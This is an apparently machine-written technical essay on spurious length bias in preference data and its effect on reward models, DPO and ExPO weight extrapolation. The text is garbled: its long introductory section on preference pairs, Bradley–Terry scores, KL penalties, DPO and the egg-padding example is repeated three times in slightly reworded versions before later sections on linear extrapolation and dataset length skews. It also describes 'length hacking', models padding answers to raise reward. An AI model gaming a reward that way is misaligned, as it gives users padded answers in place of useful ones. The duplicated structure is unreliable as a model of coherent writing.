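# Spurious length bias in preference data and its effect on alignment methods

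## Preference training and arithmetic on a model's weights

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Language models pick it up in preference training, the stage in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people (or other models) judged better. Most of its effects are easy to see because the model writes more, but its effect on a method called ExPO is puzzling. ExPO measures how preference training changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and moves them further in the same direction. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to improve all twelve of the preference-trained models they took, with no further training. Yet when they sorted the training data so that a model learned first from pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer, ExPO produced almost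 no improvement, and in one run none at all.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A pretrained language model only continues text. If a user asks it for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces an SFT model. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 of these demonstrations, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million.

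Demonstrations show the model acceptable answers but never worse ones to avoid, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an expert answer themselves. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the classic setup, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks one. Now a strong model often picks instead. GPT-4 supplied the labels for UltraFeedback, the dataset of about 61,000 training pairs used in the controlled ExPO experiments. Some developers don't judge individual answers at all. Lambert notes that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so any habit that distinguishes the two models is also correlated with the label.

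To learn from pairs one needs an account of how a choice between two answers comes about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

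where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

This formula is a simplification, and people's actual preferences violate its assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists the main violations, which are that preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and that different annotators want different things. The formula puts all of these preferences on a single scale. It also combines an annotator's regard for accuracy and bias toward longer responses into one number, from which the two can't be separated.

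A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, and train the whole on the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with y_w for the chosen answer ("winner") and y_l for the rejected one ("loser"). If the model already scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it has the pair the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average. The loss contains the label but no reason for the label, so any property that helps to predict which answer won will lower it.

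### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drive the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

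π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over answers written by the model being trained. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. A large β keeps the model being trained close to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty, which are that it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and that it keeps the answers varied.

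The KL penalty limits how far the model moves, regardless of what the model is learning. Learning to answer correctly and learning to pad both increase the KL divergence, and if the reward model scores padded answers higher, some of the movement the penalty allows will go toward padding. Raheja and Pochhi attribute "length hacking", the growth of answers under preference training, to the combination of a biased reward model and too weak a penalty.

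RLHF mostly uses two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to estimate how good an answer is relative to expectation, and cuts off an update once it has moved a token's probability too far in the intended direction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it doesn't need the second network.

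Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact about the objective above, namely that one can write down its best solution exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

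r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of an answer. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07. Used as a reward model, the trained model then gives the chosen answer a 53% chance of being preferred. To reach 73%, the two ratios would have to differ by a factor of about 22,000. This is less extreme than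 it sounds because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, which also allows length to affect the loss. Each training step raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks wrongly.

Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO's KL penalty constrains the model only at the ideal solution, not during the training that leads there, which is one reason DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO in careful comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and quick to rerun on new data. That convenience has made DPO the main method in open research on preference training, including most of the controlled ExPO experiments.

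### Spurious features, and why length

Suppose a prompt asks how to hard-boil an egg. One answer gives the method in two sentences. A second answer contains the same two sentences, but opens by calling this a great question and closes by repeating the method in other words. These additions don't make the answer more useful. If annotators still choose the second answer 60% of the time, its fitted Bradley–Terry score will be higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and a reward model that fits the data well will add 0.41 for the padding.

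The padding in this example is a spurious feature, a property of answers that correlates with the preference label in the data but does not itself make an answer better. Zheng and colleagues use the term in the same sense, with length as their example. A model that relies on a spurious feature can look good on data like its training data. Problems appear when the feature stops correlating with quality, for instance when a training algorithm optimizes for reward and adding words is the easiest way to increase it.

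Length has become the standard test case partly because it is easy to measure. Counting tokens takes a line of code, and experimenters can use the same count to sort or balance a dataset by length and observe the effect. Another bias that Lambert mentions, the tendency of model judges to prefer text that resembles their own, is harder to measure because one must first define resemblance. Length bias is also common. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to both human annotators and reward models, and Lambert attributes it to judges such as GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found that in UltraFeedback, which was not built to favour long answers, the chosen answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277.

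That difference of 42 tokens does not prove a bias, because longer answers are often better. Lambert gives two replies to a question about sleeping well. The first, in the style of an early language model, is one sentence on regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second fills half a page, and some of the extra length is useful advice, such as getting light in the morning, getting up if you cannot sleep, and seeing a clinician if the problem persists. An annotator who prefers the second reply may be responding to the advice, the layout or the length, and the label will be the same in each case. Length is thus partly informative about quality, and a repair that removed all preference for length would also remove some of what annotators were right to reward. This makes length a harder test than an obviously irrelevant feature would be, and I think it is also a fairer one.

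## Preference training and arithmetic on a model's weights

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Language models pick it up in preference training, when developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models judged better. Most of its effects are easy to see because the model writes more, but its effect on a method called ExPO is harder to explain. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ExPO, which calculates how preference training changed a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and moves them further in the same direction. The paper applied ExPO to twelve models that had already gone through preference training and improved all of them without further training. But when the training data was sorted so that a model learned first from the pairs in which the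 preferred answer was much longer, ExPO barely improved the model, and in one run did not improve it at all.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which produces the SFT model. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used about 10,000 such demonstrations, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million.

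Demonstrations show the model acceptable answers but no worse ones to avoid, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an expert answer. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the classic setup, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks one. Now a strong model often makes the choice instead. GPT-4, for example, labeled UltraFeedback, the dataset of about 61,000 training pairs used in the controlled ExPO experiments. Some developers label answers according to which model wrote them. Lambert notes that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Any habit that differs between the two models is then correlated with the label.

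To learn from pairs one needs an account of how a choice between two answers comes about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

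where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

This is a simplification, and human preferences don't always fit it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two violations. Preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and different annotators want different things. The formula puts all of this on a single scale, so an annotator's preference for accuracy and the same annotator's bias toward length are combined into one number and can't be separated from that number alone.

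A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, and train the whole on the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with y_w for the chosen answer ("winner") and y_l for the rejected one ("loser"). If the model already scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it has the pair the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average. The loss contains the label but no reason for the label, so any property that helps to predict which answer won will lower it.

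### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this would drive the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

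Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over answers written by the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. A large β keeps the model close to where it started. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and keeps its answers varied.

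The KL penalty limits how far the model moves for any reason. Learning to answer correctly and learning to pad both increase the KL divergence, and if the reward model scores padded answers higher, some of the model's movement will be toward padding. Raheja and Pochhi attribute "length hacking", the growth in answer length under preference training, to the combination of a biased reward model and too weak a penalty.

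Two algorithms are common in RLHF. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, and stops pushing a token's probability in the intended direction once it has moved too far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that second network by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the group's average.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact about the objective above, namely that one can write down its best solution exactly:

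π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. It is too expensive to compute in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

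L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

Each of the two log terms, multiplied by β, is an implicit reward, where the log is of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of an answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then about +0.07 and −0.07, which give the chosen answer a 53% chance of being preferred. To reach 73%, the two ratios would have to differ by a factor of about 22,000. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. This sum also allows length to affect the loss directly. Each training step pushes the model towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the implicit reward currently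 ranks wrongly.

Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO's KL constraint applies only at the ideal solution and that nothing actively restrains the model before it reaches that point. They think this explains why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and quick to rerun on new data.

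### Spurious features, and why length

Suppose a prompt asks how to hard-boil an egg. One answer says, in two sentences, to cover the egg with cold water and bring it to the boil, then leave it for ten minutes. A second answer contains the same two sentences, but opens by calling this a great question and closes by repeating the method in other words. The added text doesn't make the answer more useful. If annotators still prefer the second answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry scores that fit their choices differ by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and a reward model that fits the data well will score the padded answer about 0.41 higher.

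The extra length in this example is a spurious feature, meaning a property of answers that correlates with the preference label in the data but does not itself make an answer better. Zheng and colleagues use the term in the same sense, with length as their example. A model that relies on a spurious feature can appear to work well on data like its training data. Problems arise when the feature no longer correlates with quality, for instance when a training algorithm that optimizes for high rewards can raise them most easily by adding words.

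Length has become the standard test case partly because it is easy to measure. An experimenter can count tokens with a line of code, then use the counts to sort or balance a dataset and observe the effect. Lambert also mentions that model judges tend to prefer text resembling their own, but measuring that bias requires first defining resemblance. Length bias is also common. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to both human annotators and reward models, and Lambert attributes it to judges such as GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues report that chosen answers in the UltraFeedback training set average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277.

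Longer answers are often better, so that difference of 42 tokens does not prove a bias. Lambert prints two replies to a question about sleeping well. The first, in the style of an early language model, is one sentence on regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second is several times as long, and some of the extra length is useful advice, such as getting light in the morning, getting up if you cannot sleep, and seeing a clinician if the problem persists. An annotator who prefers the second reply may be responding to the advice, the layout or the length, and the label will be the same in each case. A repair that removed all preference for length would also remove some of what annotators were right to reward, so length is a harder test than an obviously irrelevant feature.

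### Moving along the line between two models

A model's weights form one long list of numbers, about seven billion of them in a 7B model. Write θ0 for the list in the SFT model and θ1 for the list in the aligned model, the one that comes out of preference training. Both lists have the same length and order, so one can subtract them entry by entry. The difference Δθ = θ1 − θ0 is the weight change, and it defines a straight line through the two models:

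θ(γ) = θ0 + γΔθ = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ1

Setting γ between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the two models, and this is interpolation. Setting γ above 1 continues past the aligned model, and this is extrapolation. For extrapolation it is handier to count from the aligned model, so Zheng and colleagues write θ1 + αΔθ, with α = γ − 1. Suppose one weight stood at 0.50 before preference training and at 0.52 after it:

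| γ | α | Value of the weight | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | SFT model |
| 0.5 | – | 0.51 | interpolated |
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | aligned model |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | extrapolated |

The same γ applies to every weight. At γ = 2, a weight that fell from −0.30 to −0.33 in training becomes −0.36, and a weight that training left unchanged stays the same. The operation takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight, and it needs no training data.

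Moving a model's weights further along a straight line is not guaranteed to produce the same model as more training. One body of work on this, called *Linear Dynamics*, has had mixed results.

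## Preference training and arithmetic on a model's weights

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Language models pick it up in preference training, when developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models judged better. Most of its effects are easy to see because the model writes more, but its effect on a method called ExPO is puzzling. ExPO takes the change that preference training made to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and pushes the weights further in the same direction. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) used it to improve twelve models that had already gone through preference training, without training them further. But when they sorted the training data so that a model learned first from the pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer,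 ExPO hardly improved the model, and in one run it didn't improve it at all.

### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict each answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which produces the SFT model. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe used about 10,000 of these prompt-answer pairs, and the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million.

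Demonstrations show the model an acceptable answer but never a worse one to avoid, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an expert answer. The next stage therefore uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the classic setup, the SFT model writes both answers and a person picks one. Now a strong model often does the picking. GPT-4, for example, labeled UltraFeedback, the dataset of about 61,000 training pairs used in the controlled ExPO experiments. Some developers instead label answers according to which model wrote them. Lambert notes that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Any habit that distinguishes the two models therefore correlates with the label.

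To learn from pairs one needs an account of how a choice between two answers comes about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

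where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

The formula is a simplification, and human preferences don't always fit it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe two violations in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and different annotators want different things. The formula reduces all of this to a single score, which combines annotators' preference for accuracy with their preference for longer responses, so the two can't be distinguished from the score alone.

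A reward model is a model that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers usually take the SFT model, add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, and train the whole on the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

with y_w for the chosen answer ("winner") and y_l for the rejected one ("loser"). If the model already scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31; if it has the pair the wrong way round by 1 point, the loss is 1.31. Training lowers the average. The loss contains the label but no reason for the label, so any property that helps to predict which answer won will lower it.

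### Training against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to restrain it, this would drive the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

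Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π_θ / π_ref) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. A large β keeps the trained model close to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is still accurate, and it keeps the answers varied.

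The KL penalty limits how far the model moves, whatever the reason. Learning to answer correctly and learning to pad both increase the KL divergence, and if the reward model favors padding, some of the movement will be toward padding. Raheja and Pochhi attribute "length hacking", the growth of answers under preference training, to a biased reward model combined with too weak a penalty.

RLHF often uses one of two algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) or group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and cuts off an update once it has moved a token's probability too far in the intended direction. GRPO replaces the second network's estimate with a group average. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average for the group.

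Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without both the separate reward model and the sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact about the objective above, namely that one can write down its best solution exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. It is too expensive to compute in practice, because it runs over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and solve for the reward:

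r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

Each of the two β log terms is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then about +0.07 and −0.07, which imply a 53% probability that the chosen answer is preferred. To reach 73%, the two ratios would have to differ by a factor of about 22,000. This is less extreme than it sounds because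 an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, which also gives length a separate way to affect the loss. Each training step pushes the model towards chosen answers and away from rejected ones, most strongly on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly.

Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the ideal solution and that nothing actively enforces it during training. They take this to explain why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO in several comparisons, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is simple and quick to rerun on new data.

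### Spurious features, and why length

For example, a prompt might ask how to hard-boil an egg. One answer says in two sentences to cover the egg with cold water and bring it to the boil, then leave it for ten minutes. A second answer contains the same two sentences, but opens by calling this a great question and closes by rephrasing the method. These additions don't improve the instructions. If annotators still choose the second answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry scores that fit their choices differ by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and a reward model that fits the data well will score the padded answer about 0.41 higher.

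The extra length in this example is a spurious feature, which is a property of answers that correlates with the preference label in the data but does not itself make an answer better. Zheng and colleagues use the term in the same sense, with length as their example. A model that relies on a spurious feature can look good on data like its training data. Problems start when the feature no longer tracks quality, for instance when a training algorithm searches for high rewards and adding words is the easiest way to get them.

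Length has become the standard test case partly because it is easy to measure. Counting tokens takes a line of code, and an experimenter can use the same line to sort or balance a dataset by length and observe the effect. Another bias that Lambert mentions, the tendency of model judges to prefer text that resembles their own, is harder to measure because one must first define resemblance. Length bias is also common. Raheja and Pochhi attribute it to both human annotators and reward models, and Lambert attributes it to judges such as GPT-4. In the UltraFeedback training set, the chosen answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, according to Zheng and colleagues.

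That difference of 42 tokens does not prove a bias, because longer answers are often better. Lambert prints two replies to a question about sleeping well. The first, in the style of an early language model, is one sentence on regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The second is several times as long, and some of the extra length is useful advice, such as getting light in the morning, getting up if you cannot sleep, and seeing a clinician if the problem persists. An annotator who prefers the second reply may be responding to the advice, the layout or the length, and the label will be the same in each case. A repair that removed all preference for length would lose some of what annotators were right to reward, so length is a harder test of a repair than an obviously irrelevant feature.

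### Moving along the line between two models

A model's weights form one long list of numbers, about seven billion of them in a 7B model. Write θ0 for the list in the SFT model and θ1 for the list in the aligned model, the one that comes out of preference training. Both lists have the same length and order, so one can subtract them entry by entry. The difference Δθ = θ1 − θ0 is the weight change, and it defines a straight line through the two models:

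θ(γ) = θ0 + γΔθ = (1 − γ)θ0 + γθ1

Setting γ between 0 and 1 gives a blend of the two models, and this is interpolation. Setting γ above 1 continues past the aligned model, and this is extrapolation. For extrapolation it is handier to count from the aligned model, so Zheng and colleagues write θ1 + αΔθ, with α = γ − 1. Suppose one weight stood at 0.50 before preference training and at 0.52 after it:

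| γ | α | Value of the weight | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | SFT model |
| 0.5 | – | 0.51 | interpolated |
| 1 | 0 | 0.52 | aligned model |
| 2 | 1 | 0.54 | extrapolated |

The same γ applies to every weight. At γ = 2, a weight that training lowered from −0.30 to −0.33 becomes −0.36, and a weight that training didn't change keeps its value.

Extrapolating a model's weights along a straight line may not produce the weights that more training would have produced. Some of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, of a maths answer for example, replaces the reward model. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extended a line through two checkpoints of a single run. Scores on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, rose with moderate extrapolation and fell with more. The paper attributes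 the fall to the rough estimate of the slope that two checkpoints give, since a large multiplier magnifies the error. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) directly compares predicted and real weights for a small maths model, extrapolating from its first 75 training steps. By step 500, the similarity in direction between the predicted and real changes had dropped from 0.72 to 0.35, where 1 means the same direction, and the predicted change was 2.7 times as large as the real one. An extrapolated model may still be good, but it needs to be tested.

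The effect of extrapolating between two models depends as much on how the models differ as on how far one extrapolates. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, a different group, based at Meta, trained models to write contest programs, starting from a shared SFT model. Some runs used a strict reward, which required a program to pass every test, and others used a loose one, which skipped the large inputs and so tolerated slow programs. Extrapolating from the loose model past the strict one produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory, but more wrong answers. They argue that such a result is interpretable only if the two models share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect, because otherwise the direction mixes several changes. Ordinary preference training does not meet that condition, since the difference between an SFT model and its aligned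 successor includes everything the labels rewarded, both better content and greater length, and γ multiplies all of it.

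## How longer answers come to be favoured in preference data and reward models

Preference datasets vary in how strongly their labels favour length. In UltraFeedback, the chosen answers are on average 15% longer than the rejected ones. A few very long answers could produce such a gap, so it is also useful to measure the share of pairs in which the longer answer was chosen. That share is the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer answer.

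Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, computed the share of pairs in which the longer answer is chosen for three text datasets, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did so for three datasets whose questions concern an image. An audit in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) found that the shorter answer is chosen in 40.3% of pairs in a pool called Human-155k. The longer answer is therefore chosen in at most 59.7% of pairs, since some pairs tie in length.

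| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is chosen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Stack | 59.6% | Singhal and colleagues |
| RLCD | 63.1% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Human-155k | at most 59.7% | *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* |
| VLFeedback (images) | 59.8% | Li and colleagues |
| RLHF-V (images) | 67.8% | Li and colleagues |
| POVID (images) | 31.5% | Li and colleagues |

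These skews are mild. Outside POVID, the rule would still get 32% to 44% of the pairs wrong. Some datasets have almost no skew. The chosen answers in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, and length alone could not tell them apart. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found largely similar statistics for the chosen and rejected answers in Tülu 3's preference data. Similar average lengths can also hide a skew in one part of the data. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) describes pairs labelled for the tastes of different imagined users. The chosen and rejected answers are similar in length overall, but the chosen ones are clearly longer where the imagined users are AI professors.

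Developers often train on a selected part of a dataset, and selection can reverse the length skew even if they never look at length. The Human-155k audit examined the 10% of pairs that each of several methods rated most useful. With TracIn, which uses gradients to estimate how much a training example helps on a target task, the chosen answer was the shorter one in 80.6% of the selected pairs, compared with 39.9% under random selection. The audit is descriptive and doesn't show that length caused either the original labels or any later failure.

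### Where the skew comes from

Longer answers often contain more content. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that longer replies on StackExchange tend to get more upvotes from other users. The paper considers this natural because a longer reply usually reflects more effort, which may have made it better.

But raters also favour length that brings no such benefit. According to *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all have strong format biases, and the preference for longer answers persists even when their quality is equal or lower. In the comparisons of clinical answers in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, but preference scores were negatively associated with the qualities that matter for safety.

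An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing an answer's style while keeping its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, list formatting or jargon. The model then rewrote each exaggerated answer into a plain one, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over five features, the correlation between the exaggerated feature and human preference was −0.12, so people slightly disliked the additions. This suggests that part of the advantage of long answers in ordinary data comes from their content. The control is imperfect, though, because the verbose answer in the paper's example, which is about exercise, also gains a few specifics, including a recommended 30 minutes a day.

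Finally, the way developers build pairs can skew length before anyone judges an answer. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, many chosen answers come from large proprietary models and most rejected ones from smaller models. Short answers are more common among the rejected ones, but the paper warns that this need not indicate a bias towards verbosity, as the smaller models may have written worse answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* paired weak models with each other and found the opposite pattern. The rejected answers were generally longer, perhaps because the weaker model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. In POVID, too, the longer answer is usually the rejected one. Its rejected answers are standard answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often add description, which would explain the extra length.

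The extent to which length is a spurious signal therefore depends on the dataset. A long StackExchange reply may well deserve its votes, but a long clinical answer may be preferred even when it is no safer than a shorter one.

### From a mild skew to a reward for length

The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network has extracted from the answer. Consider one feature f with weight w, and ignore the others, so that the score is r = w·f. For one pair the loss is −log σ(w·Δf), where Δf is the feature's value in the chosen answer minus its value in the rejected one. If w starts at zero, the slope of the loss there is

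dL/dw = −½ Δf

Averaged over the dataset, the first training steps therefore change w in proportion to the mean of Δf. Length is useful early in training because its mean Δf is +42 tokens in UltraFeedback and the same feature is available for every prompt. It is also easy to compute. Whether an answer gives the correct dose of a drug is also a feature, but it helps with only a few pairs, and the network can compute it only if it has learned the correct dose.

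Li and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same problem in reward models for questions about images. They argue that models with limited capacity tend to learn easy features first, and that text is easier to learn from than images. When they removed the images from both training and testing, accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data fell by only 1.2 percentage points on average, so the models could predict most labels without the images. Length explained little of their accuracy, which fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the test pairs by length. Other textual clues remained, including the irrelevant descriptions in POVID's rejected answers.

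A weak preference in the data can then become a strong one in the reward. Suppose a reward model has learned that an answer 42 tokens longer wins 60% of the time. As in the egg example, this corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, or just under 0.01 per token. If the score keeps rising at that rate, an answer 400 tokens longer gains 3.9 points, which implies a 98% chance of being preferred. Real reward models need not be linear, but if the dataset has few pairs that differ so much in length, training does little to correct the estimate.

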